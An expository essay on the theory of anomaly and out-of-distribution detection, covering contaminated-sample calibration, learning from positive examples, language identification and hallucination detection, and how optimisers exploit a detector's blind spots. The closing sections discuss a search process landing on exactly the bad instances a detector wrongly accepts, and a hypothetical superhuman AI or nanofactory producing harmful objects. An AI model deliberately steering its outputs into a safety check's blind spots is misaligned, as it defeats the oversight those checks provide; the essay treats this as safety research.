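The learner can find nearly the best rule without knowing π, but can't say how good that rule is. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of normal instances and 86% of the contaminated sample, and both figures are exact. Rearranging the formula for M(A) gives the false-acceptance rate as

P1(A) = P0(A) − [P0(A) − M(A)]/π.

| If the share of anomalies is | the detector accepts this share of them |
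|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 100% | 86% |

All five rows fit the data equally well. The share of anomalies, π, must be at least 9.5%, because a smaller share couldn't explain the gap between 95% and 86% even if the detector caught every anomaly. Blanchard and colleagues turn this bound into a lower confidence limit on π, which also tests whether the sample contains any anomalies.

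The user needs an upper limit on π, because false acceptance rises with π in the table. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful upper limit in general, except when the number of possible instances is finite. Some anomalies may be so similar to normal instances that no sample of a given size reveals them. The upper limit therefore has to come from a source other than the two samples.

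### Subtracting the normal scores

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) starts from a case where such knowledge is plausible. Biologists survey freshwater insects with a classifier trained on certain species, but each new catch also contains specimens of other species, which the paper calls aliens. The biologists know roughly how common the aliens are and want the detector to flag, say, 95% of them for a person to examine.

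The algorithm trains a score on normal instances, then scores both a clean sample and a contaminated one. It subtracts the normal instances' estimated contribution from the contaminated sample and uses the remainder to set the threshold. For example, suppose that 1,000 unlabelled specimens include about 900 normal ones and 100 aliens, so the proportion of aliens, π, is 10%. If 96.1% of the clean sample scores below some threshold, about 865 of the 900 normal specimens should too. If 870 unlabelled specimens score below it, the other five are presumably aliens, which is 5% of the 100 aliens. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which this estimated share is at most a target q, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

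As with conformal calibration, the guarantee holds however poor the score is. A poor score only causes more false alarms, which the algorithm does not limit.

The arithmetic in the example is fragile. The count of 870 would vary by about 11 from one sample to another, and the algorithm is trying to measure a difference of five. Liu and colleagues prove that the detector accepts at most a share q + ε of the aliens, with probability at least 1−δ, if each of the two samples has more than

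n = ½ · ln[2/(1−√(1−δ))] · (1/ε)² · [(2−π)/π]²

instances. With ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 7,900 when half the contaminated sample is anomalous, 315,000 when π is 10%, and 35 million when π is 1%. If q is also 5%, the detector is then guaranteed to catch 90% of the aliens, not 95%.

Labelling can take much less effort than the unlabelled approach. With π at 10%, a biologist who examines about 600 randomly chosen specimens should find about 60 aliens, enough for the rank method to limit false acceptance to 5% at 95% confidence. With so few aliens the threshold is cautious, and for the Gaussian anomalies with mean 4 the detector would typically reject about 8% of normal instances. The unlabelled approach makes more sense where examining an instance is expensive or where even an expert can't identify an anomaly.

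The sample bound is also pessimistic. Liu and colleagues simulated instances with nine measurements each, three or four of which were unusually high in each alien. The table shows averages over 100 runs in which the algorithm was set to catch 98% of aliens. The last column gives the false-rejection rate at the ideal threshold for the same score.

| Share of aliens | Instances per sample | Aliens caught | Normal instances rejected | Rejected at the ideal threshold |
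|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 93.2% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 100 | 90.7% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 97.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 97.0% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 97.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

With 10,000 instances and 10% aliens, the algorithm came close to its target. In 95 of 100 runs, it achieved a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with about 860,000 instances. With 100 instances and 1% aliens, the contaminated sample contains one alien on average, and the algorithm missed its target badly.

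Liu and colleagues also tested six standard data sets with a target detection rate of 95%. The detection rate was very close to the target on the three largest data sets, and the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% across the six. False alarms were more common on two image collections, especially handwritten digits, where the score separated the aliens poorly.

All these runs used the correct value of π. A user who only knows an upper limit can use that instead, and the guarantee on false acceptance still holds if anomalies tend to score higher than normal instances. The exact condition is that, at every threshold, the share of P0 scoring below it is at least as large as the share of the mixture scoring below it. The packed anomalies violate this condition when the score is distance from 0. Using an upper limit can also cause many more false rejections. The next table assumes unlimited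 data, anomalies with mean 4, a true π of 10% and a q of 5%.

| Value of π that the user supplies | The detector accepts | Anomalies accepted | Normal instances rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | −2.94 to 2.94 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 10% | −2.36 to 2.36 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 10.5% | −1.59 to 1.59 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 11% | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 13% | −0.27 to 0.27 | practically 0% | 78% |
| 100% | −0.07 to 0.07 | practically 0% | 94% |

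If the limit on the share of anomalies is set at 11% instead of 10%, the algorithm subtracts too few normal instances. About 9% of the instances that remain are then normal, and all of these have low scores. To accept only 5% of the remainder, the detector has to reject nearly half of all normal instances. A limit of 100% is always correct, but it makes the detector reject almost everything.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect on the six data sets, where overestimating π by up to one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points and false rejections by 1 to 34 points. They conclude that an accurate value of π is very important, but it is hard to get one from a small survey. If a biologist examines 300 specimens and finds 30 aliens, the 95% upper limit on π is about 13%. In the table, using that value means rejecting 78% of normal instances.

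### When the user only has a list of possible distributions

A user who has no sample of anomalies can still rule some anomalies out by assumption. Theorists describe the assumption as a set, usually infinite, of pairs of distributions (P0, P1) that might be the real ones. The learner knows the set and sees normal instances, but doesn't know which pair produced them. These theorists call the problem *out-of-distribution detection*.

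Fang and colleagues call the problem *learnable* for a given list and family of rules if some method gets as close as desired to the family's best rule for every pair on the list as the number of normal instances grows. The best rule is the one with the lowest overall error, (1−w) × false-rejection rate + w × false-acceptance rate, where w is the share of anomalies among future instances. The method isn't given w either.

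They derive a necessary condition, which is that for every w the lowest overall error equals

(1−w) × lowest false-rejection rate + w × lowest false-acceptance rate.

This condition requires the family to contain a single rule that nearly achieves the family's lowest rate of each kind of error. The learner's data don't depend on w, so the rule it picks has to do well both when nearly all future instances are normal and when nearly all are anomalies. Most families include a rule that accepts everything and another that rejects everything, so the lowest rate of each kind of error is zero. Such a family meets the condition only if it also contains a rule that makes practically no errors of either kind.

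This standard is so strict that even a learner who knows both distributions exactly can fail it, as the Gaussian anomalies with mean 4 show. If half of future instances are anomalies, the best rule rejects everything above 2. If 1% are, the best rule rejects everything above 3.15. A learner who doesn't know w can't tell which threshold is best, so the problem is not learnable in this sense. A problem that isn't learnable can still have a good detector, since the rule with threshold 2 rejects only about 2.3% of normal instances and accepts only about 2.3% of anomalies.

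Fang and colleagues prove that the problem is never learnable when the list contains all pairs, unless the family of rules is trivial. Restricting the list to pairs that don't overlap doesn't make it learnable either, at least for families with a finite VC dimension that can reject any given instance and can accept infinitely many. For ordinary neural networks, learning from such a restricted list requires a finite number of possible instances and a large enough network. The finite case includes the two million coded items, where the learner succeeded by memorising them. It also includes the 10¹²⁰ small black-and-white pictures, for which the theorem's guarantee has no practical value.

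One positive result applies when a family of limited complexity contains a perfect rule and an equal mixture of P0 and P1 has a density between 1/b and b with respect to a known volume. To see why these conditions help, let the learner choose the smallest region A that accepts all the training instances, and let A* be the perfect region.

1. Suppose A misses a share ε of normal instances. With enough training data, ε is small.
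2. The missed part of A* has probability ε/2 under the equal mixture, so its volume is at most bε/2.
3. A is no larger than A*, so the part of A outside A* is no larger than the missed part.
4. That part of A therefore has a probability of at most b²ε/2 under the mixture, which is at most b²ε of the anomalies.

With b = 2 and ε = 1%, the detector accepts at most 4% of anomalies, and this can be proved without any examples of anomalies. With b = 10, the limit is 100%. The guarantee depends on the assumption that anomalies cover everything that isn't normal, with a density that varies by a factor of at most b². Many detectors implicitly rely on the stricter assumption that anomalies are spread evenly.

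### How many normal instances are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by requiring only non-uniform learnability. A problem is *uniformly* learnable if the user can state in advance a number of normal instances that suffices for every pair on the list. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner always finishes with a good rule, but the number of instances it needs depends on the real pair and has no upper limit across the list. Garov and Chaudhuri also let the learner know w, though this makes no difference when a perfect rule exists.

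The distinction is easiest to see when the user knows that no anomaly lies within a distance τ of any normal instance. A learner that accepts only instances within τ of a training instance will never accept an anomaly, even after a single training instance. At first it will reject most normal instances, but it can measure its rejection rate on fresh normal instances and keep collecting training instances until the rate is low enough. If normal instances may be spread over any distance, nobody can say in advance how many training instances this will take. If they all lie within a known distance R of each other, the user can set an upper limit on that number in advance.

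That number can be enormous. If a single measurement has a range of 10 units and τ is 0.1, 50 well-placed training instances cover the range. With ten such measurements, covering every combination takes more than 10¹⁹ instances. Real normal instances usually occupy a small part of that space, which reduces the number needed, but a guarantee for every pair on the list must also hold when they don't.

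| What the user assumes, besides no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| A known minimum distance τ between normal instances and anomalies | yes | if normal instances lie within a known distance of each other |
| P0 or P1 has a density that changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | yes | on the same condition |
| Normal instances fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | no, with two or more measurements | no |
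| A convex region, and P0 has a density | yes | no |

The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that learning is possible whenever a simple enough family of rules contains a perfect rule. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. The family's VC dimension is 1, but a learner cannot tell from normal instances which number is excluded. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that, for the list of all pairs without overlap, no method can guarantee an expected overall error below w(1−w). If 10% of future instances are anomalies, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

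A gradually changing density works much like a minimum distance. If the anomalies' density is zero at a normal instance and can't rise quickly, accepting small balls around the training instances admits few anomalies. If the normal region is convex, everything between the training instances must be normal, so a learner that accepts only that never accepts an anomaly. But if nearly all normal instances lie on the rim of a disc, nearly every new one falls just outside the polygon formed by the old ones, and the learner keeps rejecting them, however many it has seen. Requiring P0 to have a density rules this out, because a rim has no area.

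Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have some of these convenient properties, which would help explain why detectors do better in practice than one would expect from the impossibility theorems, but they leave that question to further work. A user who relies on one of the positive rows also has to justify the value of τ, or of the maximum rate of change, and normal instances aren't enough to determine either.

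### A new kind of anomaly

Suppose the engineer has calibrated her detector on hundreds of bearing faults, whose readings have mean 4, so that it accepts readings between −2.36 and 2.36 and lets through 5% of faults. If pumps later start to fail because of blockages, which keep the readings close to 0, the detector will accept almost all of these failures. The 5% limit still holds for bearing faults, but it never covered other kinds of fault.

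If a share s of future faults is of the new kind, the overall false-acceptance rate can rise to (1−s) × 5% + s. If one fault in ten is new, that is 14.5%. In general, the rate can't exceed β plus the total variation distance between the old and new anomaly distributions. This bound is useful for small, familiar changes, such as bearing faults becoming slightly less violent, but the engineer can't estimate the distance to a kind of fault that has never occurred.

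Li and colleagues therefore list a change in either distribution as a limitation of their method. Liu and colleagues write that their type of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, because it assumes that the aliens come from a well-defined distribution. Assumptions about the list of possible pairs can also be wrong. If a fault produces a reading within τ of a healthy one, the real pair is not on the list, and the detector that accepts everything within τ of its training instances will accept that fault every time.

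A user with an unlabelled sample can keep replacing it with newer data. A bank that retrains on each month's payments, for example, will eventually extend the guarantee to a new type of fraud. But the new frauds must appear in the sample first, and in large numbers if the bank wants a proven limit, so the detector will have accepted many of them by then.

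## Bounds that become possible when the form of the concept is known

A bank that retrains its fraud detector every month still has no bound on how often the detector will accept the next new type of fraud. A bound that covers every kind of anomaly, including unforeseen ones, requires knowledge of what is normal. Call the set of instances that the detector should accept the *concept*. Suppose the user knows the form of the concept, for example that it is a rectangle with unknown edges. A detector trained only on normal instances can then avoid accepting any anomalies, and with enough examples it will also reject few normal instances.

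### Staying inside the concept

Valiant raised this problem in 1984, in the work that founded the modern theory of learning from examples. As Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis recount in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), he was happy to speak of a distribution of elephants but reluctant to assume one for everything that isn't an elephant. His learner could also ask whether a particular instance belonged to the concept. Natarajan dropped this help in 1987 and gave a fuller account two years later. The task in Natarajan's *Some Results on Learning* (1989) is as follows:

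- The learner knows a *family* of candidate concepts, and the true concept is one of them.
- It receives independent draws from an unknown distribution P0 over the true concept.
- It must output a candidate that, with probability at least 1−δ, lies wholly inside the true concept and misses at most a share ε of P0.

If a detector's acceptance region lies inside the concept, its false-acceptance rate is zero for every anomaly distribution, because anomalies lie outside the concept. The impossibility argument for unrestricted concepts does not apply here, because it requires placing all the anomalies inside the acceptance region.

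Natarajan also requires the number of examples to stay manageable. It may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, in 1/δ and in n, the number of bits needed to write down an instance. He proves that a learner of this kind exists exactly when the family meets two conditions:

- It is *closed under intersection*, which means that if two candidates overlap, the overlap is also a candidate.
- It has *polynomial dimension*. The dimension d is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different candidates on instances of up to n bits, and it may grow only polynomially in n.

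Upright rectangles meet both conditions. The overlap of two upright rectangles is another upright rectangle, so the family is closed under intersection. Each rectangle has four edges, so with k bits per coordinate there are at most 2^(4k) rectangles, and the dimension is at most 4k. Discs are not closed under intersection, because two discs can overlap in a lens. The family of all subsets is closed under intersection but fails the dimension condition, because its dimension equals the number of possible instances, which doubles with every extra bit.

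### Why the two conditions are enough, and necessary

If the family is closed under intersection, there is a smallest candidate that contains all the examples, namely the intersection of all the candidates that contain them. The *closure algorithm* outputs this candidate. The true concept is one of the sets in the intersection, so the output always lies inside it. The limit on false rejection takes four more steps:

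1. Call a candidate bad if it misses more than a share ε of P0.
2. A single example falls in a given bad candidate with probability below 1−ε, so all m examples do with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most 2^d candidates, so the probability that any bad one contains all the examples is at most 2^d · e^(−εm).
4. That is at most δ if m ≥ (1/ε) · [d ln 2 + ln(1/δ)].

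The output contains all the examples, so with this many of them it is bad with probability at most δ.

Closure under intersection is necessary. Suppose the overlap of two candidates is not itself a candidate, and the examples are drawn uniformly from that overlap. Either candidate could be the true concept, so the learner's output has to lie inside both. If ε is small enough, the output must also contain every instance in the overlap. Only the overlap meets both conditions, and the learner isn't allowed to output it.

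The dimension matters because a very large family can fit any pattern on some large set S of instances. For every subset of S, the family has a candidate that contains that subset and nothing else from S. Natarajan shows that S has at least d/(n+2) members. A learner that must not accept outsiders has to reject every member of S it hasn't seen, because a candidate that excludes those members also fits the examples. If P0 is spread evenly over S, the learner therefore has to see nearly all of S.

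The table applies the formula from step 4 with ε and δ both set to 5%. Three of its rows use the two million serial-numbered items from the impossibility argument.

| Family of candidates | Dimension | Closed under intersection | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of consecutive serial numbers | 41 | yes | 627 |
| The same runs with at most one gap | 79 | no | no number is enough |
| All subsets of the two million items | 2,000,000 | yes | 28 million |
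| Upright rectangles on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points | 38 | yes | 585 |

Allowing one gap in a run nearly doubles the dimension, which would be manageable by itself. But it also removes the guarantee, because the intersection of two runs with different gaps can have two gaps, which puts it outside the class. If the concept can be any subset, the closure algorithm accepts exactly the items it has seen, so it is memorising again.

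### The bounding box

A direct argument works for rectangles with real-number edges, where the formula doesn't apply because there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose a pump is healthy exactly when its temperature and pressure each lie within limits the engineer doesn't know. On a chart of temperature against pressure, the healthy readings fill an upright rectangle. The closure algorithm outputs the smallest upright rectangle that contains the examples, which is their bounding box.

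Draw a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the healthy readings. If at least one example falls in each strip, the box reaches into all four strips, and whatever it misses lies within them. It then misses at most ε. All m examples avoid a given strip with probability at most e^(−εm/4), so the probability that they avoid any of the four is at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is no more than δ if

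m ≥ (4/ε) · ln(4/δ).

With ε and δ both at 5%, the right-hand side is 80 × ln 80, or about 350.6. So 351 healthy readings bring the false-rejection rate down to 5% with 95% confidence, however the readings are distributed within the rectangle.

Auer and Ortner prove a similar bound for many families in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*. If the family has VC dimension v, the closure algorithm needs at most (e/ε) · [v + ln(1/δ)] examples, where e is about 2.718. The family must also have a further technical property, which they find in all the interesting intersection-closed families that they know of. Upright rectangles have VC dimension 4, so the bound gives 381 examples, slightly more than the argument with strips.

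The false-rejection rate is lower on average than one would expect from either figure. A new healthy reading falls outside the box only if it has the highest or lowest temperature or pressure among all m+1 readings. The readings are exchangeable, so the probability of this is at most 4/(m+1). The average false-rejection rate is at most 5% with 79 examples and at most about 1.1% with 351.

Knowing the form also greatly reduces the number of examples needed when there are many measurements. With ten measurements, the box has 20 faces, and the strip argument gives a bound of (20/ε) · ln(20/δ), or 2,397 examples. The guarantee based on a minimum distance between normal instances and anomalies could require more than 10¹⁹ examples.

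A single faulty reading among the examples can do a lot of harm, though, because the box stretches to include it and everything in between. By contrast, one anomaly in a calibration set moves a conformal threshold by at most one rank.

### A hole in the rectangle

Now suppose the pump resonates at certain combinations of temperature and pressure in the middle of its range, and these readings count as faults. The true concept is then a rectangle with a hole. The bounding box covers the hole, so the detector accepts every resonance fault. If all the faults are of this kind, the false-acceptance rate rises from zero to 100%.

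The engineer won't notice this by testing the detector on fresh healthy readings, because none of them come from the hole, so the false-rejection rate is as low as before. Empty patches in her chart also occur by chance, so finding one wouldn't prove there is a hole. If 351 healthy readings are spread evenly over a full rectangle and she divides it into 100 equal patches, about three will be empty.

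She could instead add rectangles with one rectangular hole to the family. Then any point she hasn't seen might lie in a small hole, so a learner that must never accept an outsider can accept only the readings it has seen. The same problem arises with Garov and Chaudhuri's family of intervals with one number missing. A larger family is more likely to contain the true concept, but there may be almost nothing the detector can safely accept.

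Labelled faults would solve the problem by providing negative examples. *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) gives an algorithm that draws a box around the positive examples, then a second box around any negative examples inside the first, and subtracts the second from the first. If the second box contains positive examples, the algorithm draws a third box around those and adds it back, and so on. The class of shapes built this way need not be closed under intersection.

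The zero false-acceptance rate therefore depends entirely on the family being right. Any set of healthy readings that fits a rectangle with a hole also fits the rectangle without the hole, so the readings can't confirm that the family is right. They can sometimes rule out a family, for example if no candidate in it contains them all.

### Allowing a few false acceptances

Few families meet Natarajan's conditions. Even half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, fail, because two of them usually overlap in a wedge, which is not a half-plane. One could let the learner output wedges and other intersections. Helmbold and colleagues note that any family fits inside a larger one that is closed under intersection, but the larger family may have a much higher VC dimension. For half-planes, the larger family consists of convex regions and has infinite VC dimension, and the learner again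 fails when the examples lie on the rim of a disc.

Gereb-Graus (1989), Shvaytser (1990) and Kivinen (1995) studied learners that may output sets outside the family and may accept a few anomalies. The learner trains only on normal instances, but its overall error must be small under D, the distribution of all instances the detector will receive, normal or not. Lee and colleagues describe the results as largely negative, with half-planes still impossible to learn.

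Denis (1998) concluded in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* that the learner needs extra information about the distribution D, and supplied it as unlabelled instances drawn from D. According to Lee and colleagues, Denis showed that every family learnable from fully labelled examples can then be learned from positive and unlabelled ones. These families include half-planes and rectangles with a hole.

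Learners commonly use the unlabelled instances by choosing a candidate that contains the positive examples and as few of the unlabelled instances as possible. In the pump example, some unlabelled readings will come from the resonance zone. A rectangle with a hole there contains fewer unlabelled readings than a rectangle without one, so the learner chooses the one with the hole.

Unlabelled data from exactly the right distribution can be hard to get. Researchers who look for genes that cause a disease, for example, have confirmed cases from specialised studies, while their unlabelled examples may come from a list of all known genes. Lee and colleagues therefore let the unlabelled sample come from another distribution R, provided that R covers D. For every set S of instances, they require

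D(S) ≤ (1/σ) · R(S)^(1/q),

where σ and q are known constants, with σ between 0 and 1 and q at least 1. If half of R is D and the other half is irrelevant material, then D(S) is at most 2R(S), so σ is ½ and q is 1.

Under this assumption they prove that every family with a finite VC dimension v is learnable. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of positive and of reference examples is

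[v + log(1/δ)] / (εσ)^(2q).

Choosing the candidate with the fewest reference instances can fail here, because irrelevant material can favour a bad candidate. The algorithm therefore repeats the search about 1/ε times, each time concentrating on the region where the previous result may be poor. It accepts an instance only if all the resulting candidates accept it.

The error ε is a share of all instances, so the guarantee gives little protection against rare anomalies. If a share π of D is anomalous, the guarantee limits the false acceptance rate only to ε/π. When one instance in a hundred is an anomaly, a detector with an overall error of 1% could accept every anomaly. At this rate, keeping false acceptance below 10% requires ε = 0.1%. For half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, the formula with σ = ½, q = 1 and δ = 5% gives about 24 million examples, before the omitted factors. Lee and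 colleagues also show that the number of examples needed can grow more slowly, roughly as 1/ε, if q is 1 and D is not too small anywhere relative to R.

The condition on R is also an assumption about the anomalies. If a new kind of fault never occurs under R, the condition implies that it never occurs under D either. If such a fault does occur under D, the guarantee does not apply.

### Identifying a language from valid strings

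Gold's 1967 model of language learning also uses only positive examples. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and shows the learner every string in K, one at a time and in any order. The learner is never told whether its guesses are right. It *identifies K in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is always K. The definition includes no deadline for reaching that point and no error rate.

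Gold proved that this is impossible for many lists, including the *regular languages*, which the simplest kind of computing machine can recognise. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof in which the strings are integers and the languages are arithmetic progressions. The proof needs only a small part of that list, namely the language of all integers and, for each integer a, the language of all integers from a upwards.

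The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this continues forever, K is "0 and above", so the learner must eventually guess that. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", which it must do for the same reason. The adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on, eventually showing every integer, so K is the language of all integers. But the learner has guessed something else infinitely often, so it has not identified K.

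### Producing valid strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require less of the learner. After each example it must output a string it hasn't seen, and from some point on these strings must all belong to K. This is trivial for the list of integer languages, because any number larger than those seen so far belongs to K, whichever language K is.

That number belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so it lies in their closure, as with the bounding box. Sometimes the closure contains only the numbers already seen, as when each language consists of an upward arithmetic progression and any finite set of extra numbers. The numbers seen so far might all be extras, so no unseen number is certain to be valid. But the learner can take the two largest numbers seen, i < j, and output j + (j − i). Once the adversary has shown all the extras and enough of the progression, the two largest numbers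 belong to the progression and so does the output, although the learner cannot tell when this has happened.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can do this for every list of infinite languages, as long as the languages can be numbered L1, L2, L3 and so on. The obvious method is to use the first language on the list that fits the examples. It can get stuck, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) also explains, if a language that contains K and more comes before K on the list, since no example will ever contradict it. Their method avoids this as follows:

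1. After t examples, consider the first t languages and keep those that contain all the examples.
2. Call a remaining language *critical* if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it. The critical languages form a chain in which each lies inside the one before.
3. Output a new string from the last critical language.

Each language that comes before K and lacks some string of K is eliminated when the adversary shows that string. Only finitely many languages come before K, so after a finite time those that remain all contain K. From then on K is critical, and every later critical language is a subset of K, so any new string from the last critical language is valid.

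The learner gives up breadth to achieve this, and may end up producing strings from an increasingly sparse part of K. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work found broad generation to be harder, and in some cases as hard as identification.

### Recognising invalid strings

Karbasi and colleagues study a detector that receives valid strings from K and can check which strings a generator produces. It must decide whether all of the generator's strings are valid, and from some point on its verdict must always be correct. The intended application is a language model that makes false statements, with K as the set of true ones.

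A detector provably exists exactly when a learner can identify K. Given such a learner, the detector checks a larger set of the generator's strings against the learner's current guess at each step. Once the guess is permanently correct, the detector will eventually find an invalid string if there is one.

Conversely, suppose a working detector exists. The learner runs it on each candidate language as if the candidate were the generator's output. Examples eventually eliminate the candidates that lack part of K, and the detector eventually eliminates those that contain K and more. The learner guesses the earliest remaining candidate, which is eventually K.

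In the integer example, let the generator produce every integer. Its output is valid if K is the language of all integers and partly invalid if K is "0 and above". As before, the adversary can extend the examples downwards each time the detector reports an invalid string. In the end all the integers are valid, but the detector has reported invalid strings infinitely often.

Generation can succeed where detection fails because valid examples can't rule out a language that contains K and more. A generator can avoid this problem by taking its strings from a small enough language, since those strings are valid in K and in every larger candidate, and it doesn't have to produce every valid string. A detector has to judge the strings that are in the larger language but not the smaller one, and the examples may fit both languages. For example, suppose K is either the nonnegative integers or all the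 integers. After seeing the numbers from 0 to 100, a generator can safely output 101, but a detector can't determine whether −1 is valid.

Labelled invalid strings remove the difficulty. The detector waits until one of the generator's strings appears with the label "invalid". Karbasi and colleagues show that this works for every numbered list, and take it as support for training language models with human feedback. But their proof assumes that every possible string eventually appears with a correct label. They leave open how many invalid examples a detector needs in practice.

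Even without such labels, the result doesn't rule out a useful one-sided detector, because it concerns exact verdicts. The list of integer languages is closed under intersection, and the closure algorithm accepts the smallest number seen and everything above it. The algorithm never identifies K if K is the language of all integers, but it never accepts an invalid number, whatever K is. If the examples and a new valid number are drawn independently from the same distribution over K, the algorithm rejects the new number only if it is smaller than all m examples, which happens with probability at most 1/(m+1).

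## What happens when candidates are searched for instead of sampled

In the integer example, the limit on false rejection holds only if the new number comes from the same distribution as the examples. A pump meets a similar condition fairly well, because the detector doesn't affect its next reading. A program that keeps altering a design until a detector accepts it doesn't meet the condition. Such a program, an *optimiser*, picks instances that do well on some goal, such as low cost, and may use the detector's verdict as a constraint on the search.

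Searching for candidates breaks exchangeability, as drift does. But unlike a pump's drift, which is unrelated to the detector, a search can end at exactly the instances that the detector wrongly accepts. How much can still be proved depends on how the search produces its candidates.

### One draw, the best of N draws, and free search

Suppose an optimiser searches for the highest value that the Gaussian detector will accept, where the detector accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose also that a strip just below 1.96, about 0.000017 wide, contains bad instances. The strip holds one millionth of P0, so the source of normal instances occasionally produces a bad one too. The detector accepts everything in the strip.

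| How the optimiser gets its candidate | Chance that the candidate is bad |
|---|---|
| One draw from P0 | 0.0001% |
| The highest accepted value among 1,000 draws | 0.1% |
| The highest accepted value among a million draws | 63% |
| Free search over all values | 100% |

The detector is the same in all four rows. The first three rows obey a bound that comes from the density ratio. Let Q be the distribution of the candidates, and suppose that no instance is more than K times as probable under Q as under P0. Adding up the probabilities of all the instances in the bad set B gives

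Q(B) ≤ K · P0(B).

K is 1 for a single draw and at most N for the best of N draws. The winner can be a given instance only if at least one draw is that instance, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single draw. With a one-in-a-million hazard, the chance that the best of 1,000 draws is bad is at most one in a thousand. The bound holds for every goal, including goals like this one that favour bad instances.

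Free search has no finite K here, because it always returns the top edge of the acceptance region, and any exact value has probability zero under P0. If there are finitely many possible instances, K can be as large as one divided by the probability of the chosen instance. For a long computer file, that is too large to be useful.

Search also weakens the limit on false rejection. If the optimiser submits the highest of ten draws from P0 without using the detector, the detector rejects the submission 22% of the time. With 100 draws, the rate is 92%. The density-ratio argument limits this rate to Nα for N draws, and when α is 5%, that limit reaches 100% at 20 draws.

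The cap of N applies only if all the draws come from P0, but many optimisers retrain their generator on the best results so far. Suppose a generator learns to reproduce its best-of-ten outputs exactly. The best of ten new draws is then as extreme as the best of 100 draws from P0. Each such round multiplies the cap by ten, so after six rounds the output is as extreme as the best of a million draws from P0.

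The bound avoids the impossibility argument because the candidates no longer come from an arbitrary anomaly distribution. Whoever builds the optimiser controls how far Q can depart from P0, but still needs to know that bad instances are rare under P0. Inspecting three million normal instances without finding a bad one gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, provided the inspector would recognise a bad instance. To get the same one-in-a-thousand limit for the best of a million draws, the inspector would need to inspect about three billion instances.

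A detector can't enforce a cap on K because it evaluates one candidate at a time. A value of 1.95996 looks the same whether it came from a single lucky draw or a long search. The cap has to be part of the procedure that produces candidates. The detector can still complement the cap, since any bad instances it rejects drop out of B.

Labelled bad examples don't solve the problem of free search either. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines an AI with superhuman engineering ability that has seen millions of acceptable burritos and millions of unacceptable burritos and other objects. The commenter expects a disaster if people then ask it for things that resemble the first group more than the second, because the examples can't cover most of the large space of possible objects.

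### Bits of unnaturalness

The burrito example comes from *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, in which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a measure of how far a search has departed from normal instances. She imagines a nanofactory, a machine that assembles objects atom by atom, with files that describe the atoms of some real burritos. An idealised learner with unlimited computing power infers from these files a distribution b, which takes the place of P0.

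A burrito drawn from b should be about as safe as an ordinary one. But the factory may be able to print only some arrangements of atoms, and Taylor points out that sampling from b restricted to those could be dangerous. The learner gives every arrangement a nonzero probability, so b does not exclude burritos that contain tiny hostile AIs. If those are the only printable burritos, the factory is certain to print one, however improbable they were under b.

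Let f be the distribution that the factory actually samples from. Its *bits of unnaturalness* are

u = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x).

This is the base-2 logarithm of K. The best of 1,000 draws has at most about 10 bits, and doubling the draws raises that limit by one bit. If f is b restricted to printable burritos, u depends only on how common printable burritos are under b. In that case, u is 3 bits if one burrito in eight is printable and about 40 bits if one in a trillion is.

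Taylor uses the measure to bound average harm. For any cost that is never negative,

average cost under f ≤ 2^u · average cost under b.

The proof is the same as for bad instances, except that it measures how much harm each instance does instead of classing it as good or bad. At 3 bits, the factory's burritos do at most eight times as much harm on average as burritos drawn from b.

Taylor also lists several problems, including paralysis, because any new way of making burritos produces ones that the old ways almost never did. Suppose a new machine always makes the same choice on 40 independent details, such as which way the tortilla is folded, and each choice appears in half of ordinary burritos. Its burritos have 40 bits of unnaturalness, as many as the one-in-a-trillion case, but are harmless. Taylor sees no clear way to decide which departures are safe.

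Another problem is that the average harm from an ordinary burrito may already be enormous, because making one could change the course of history for the worse through a long chain of small effects. Normally, equally large benefits balance this harm, but a single bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half of burritos with good effects. The bound still holds, since it covers only harm, but it doesn't rule out an enormous net harm.

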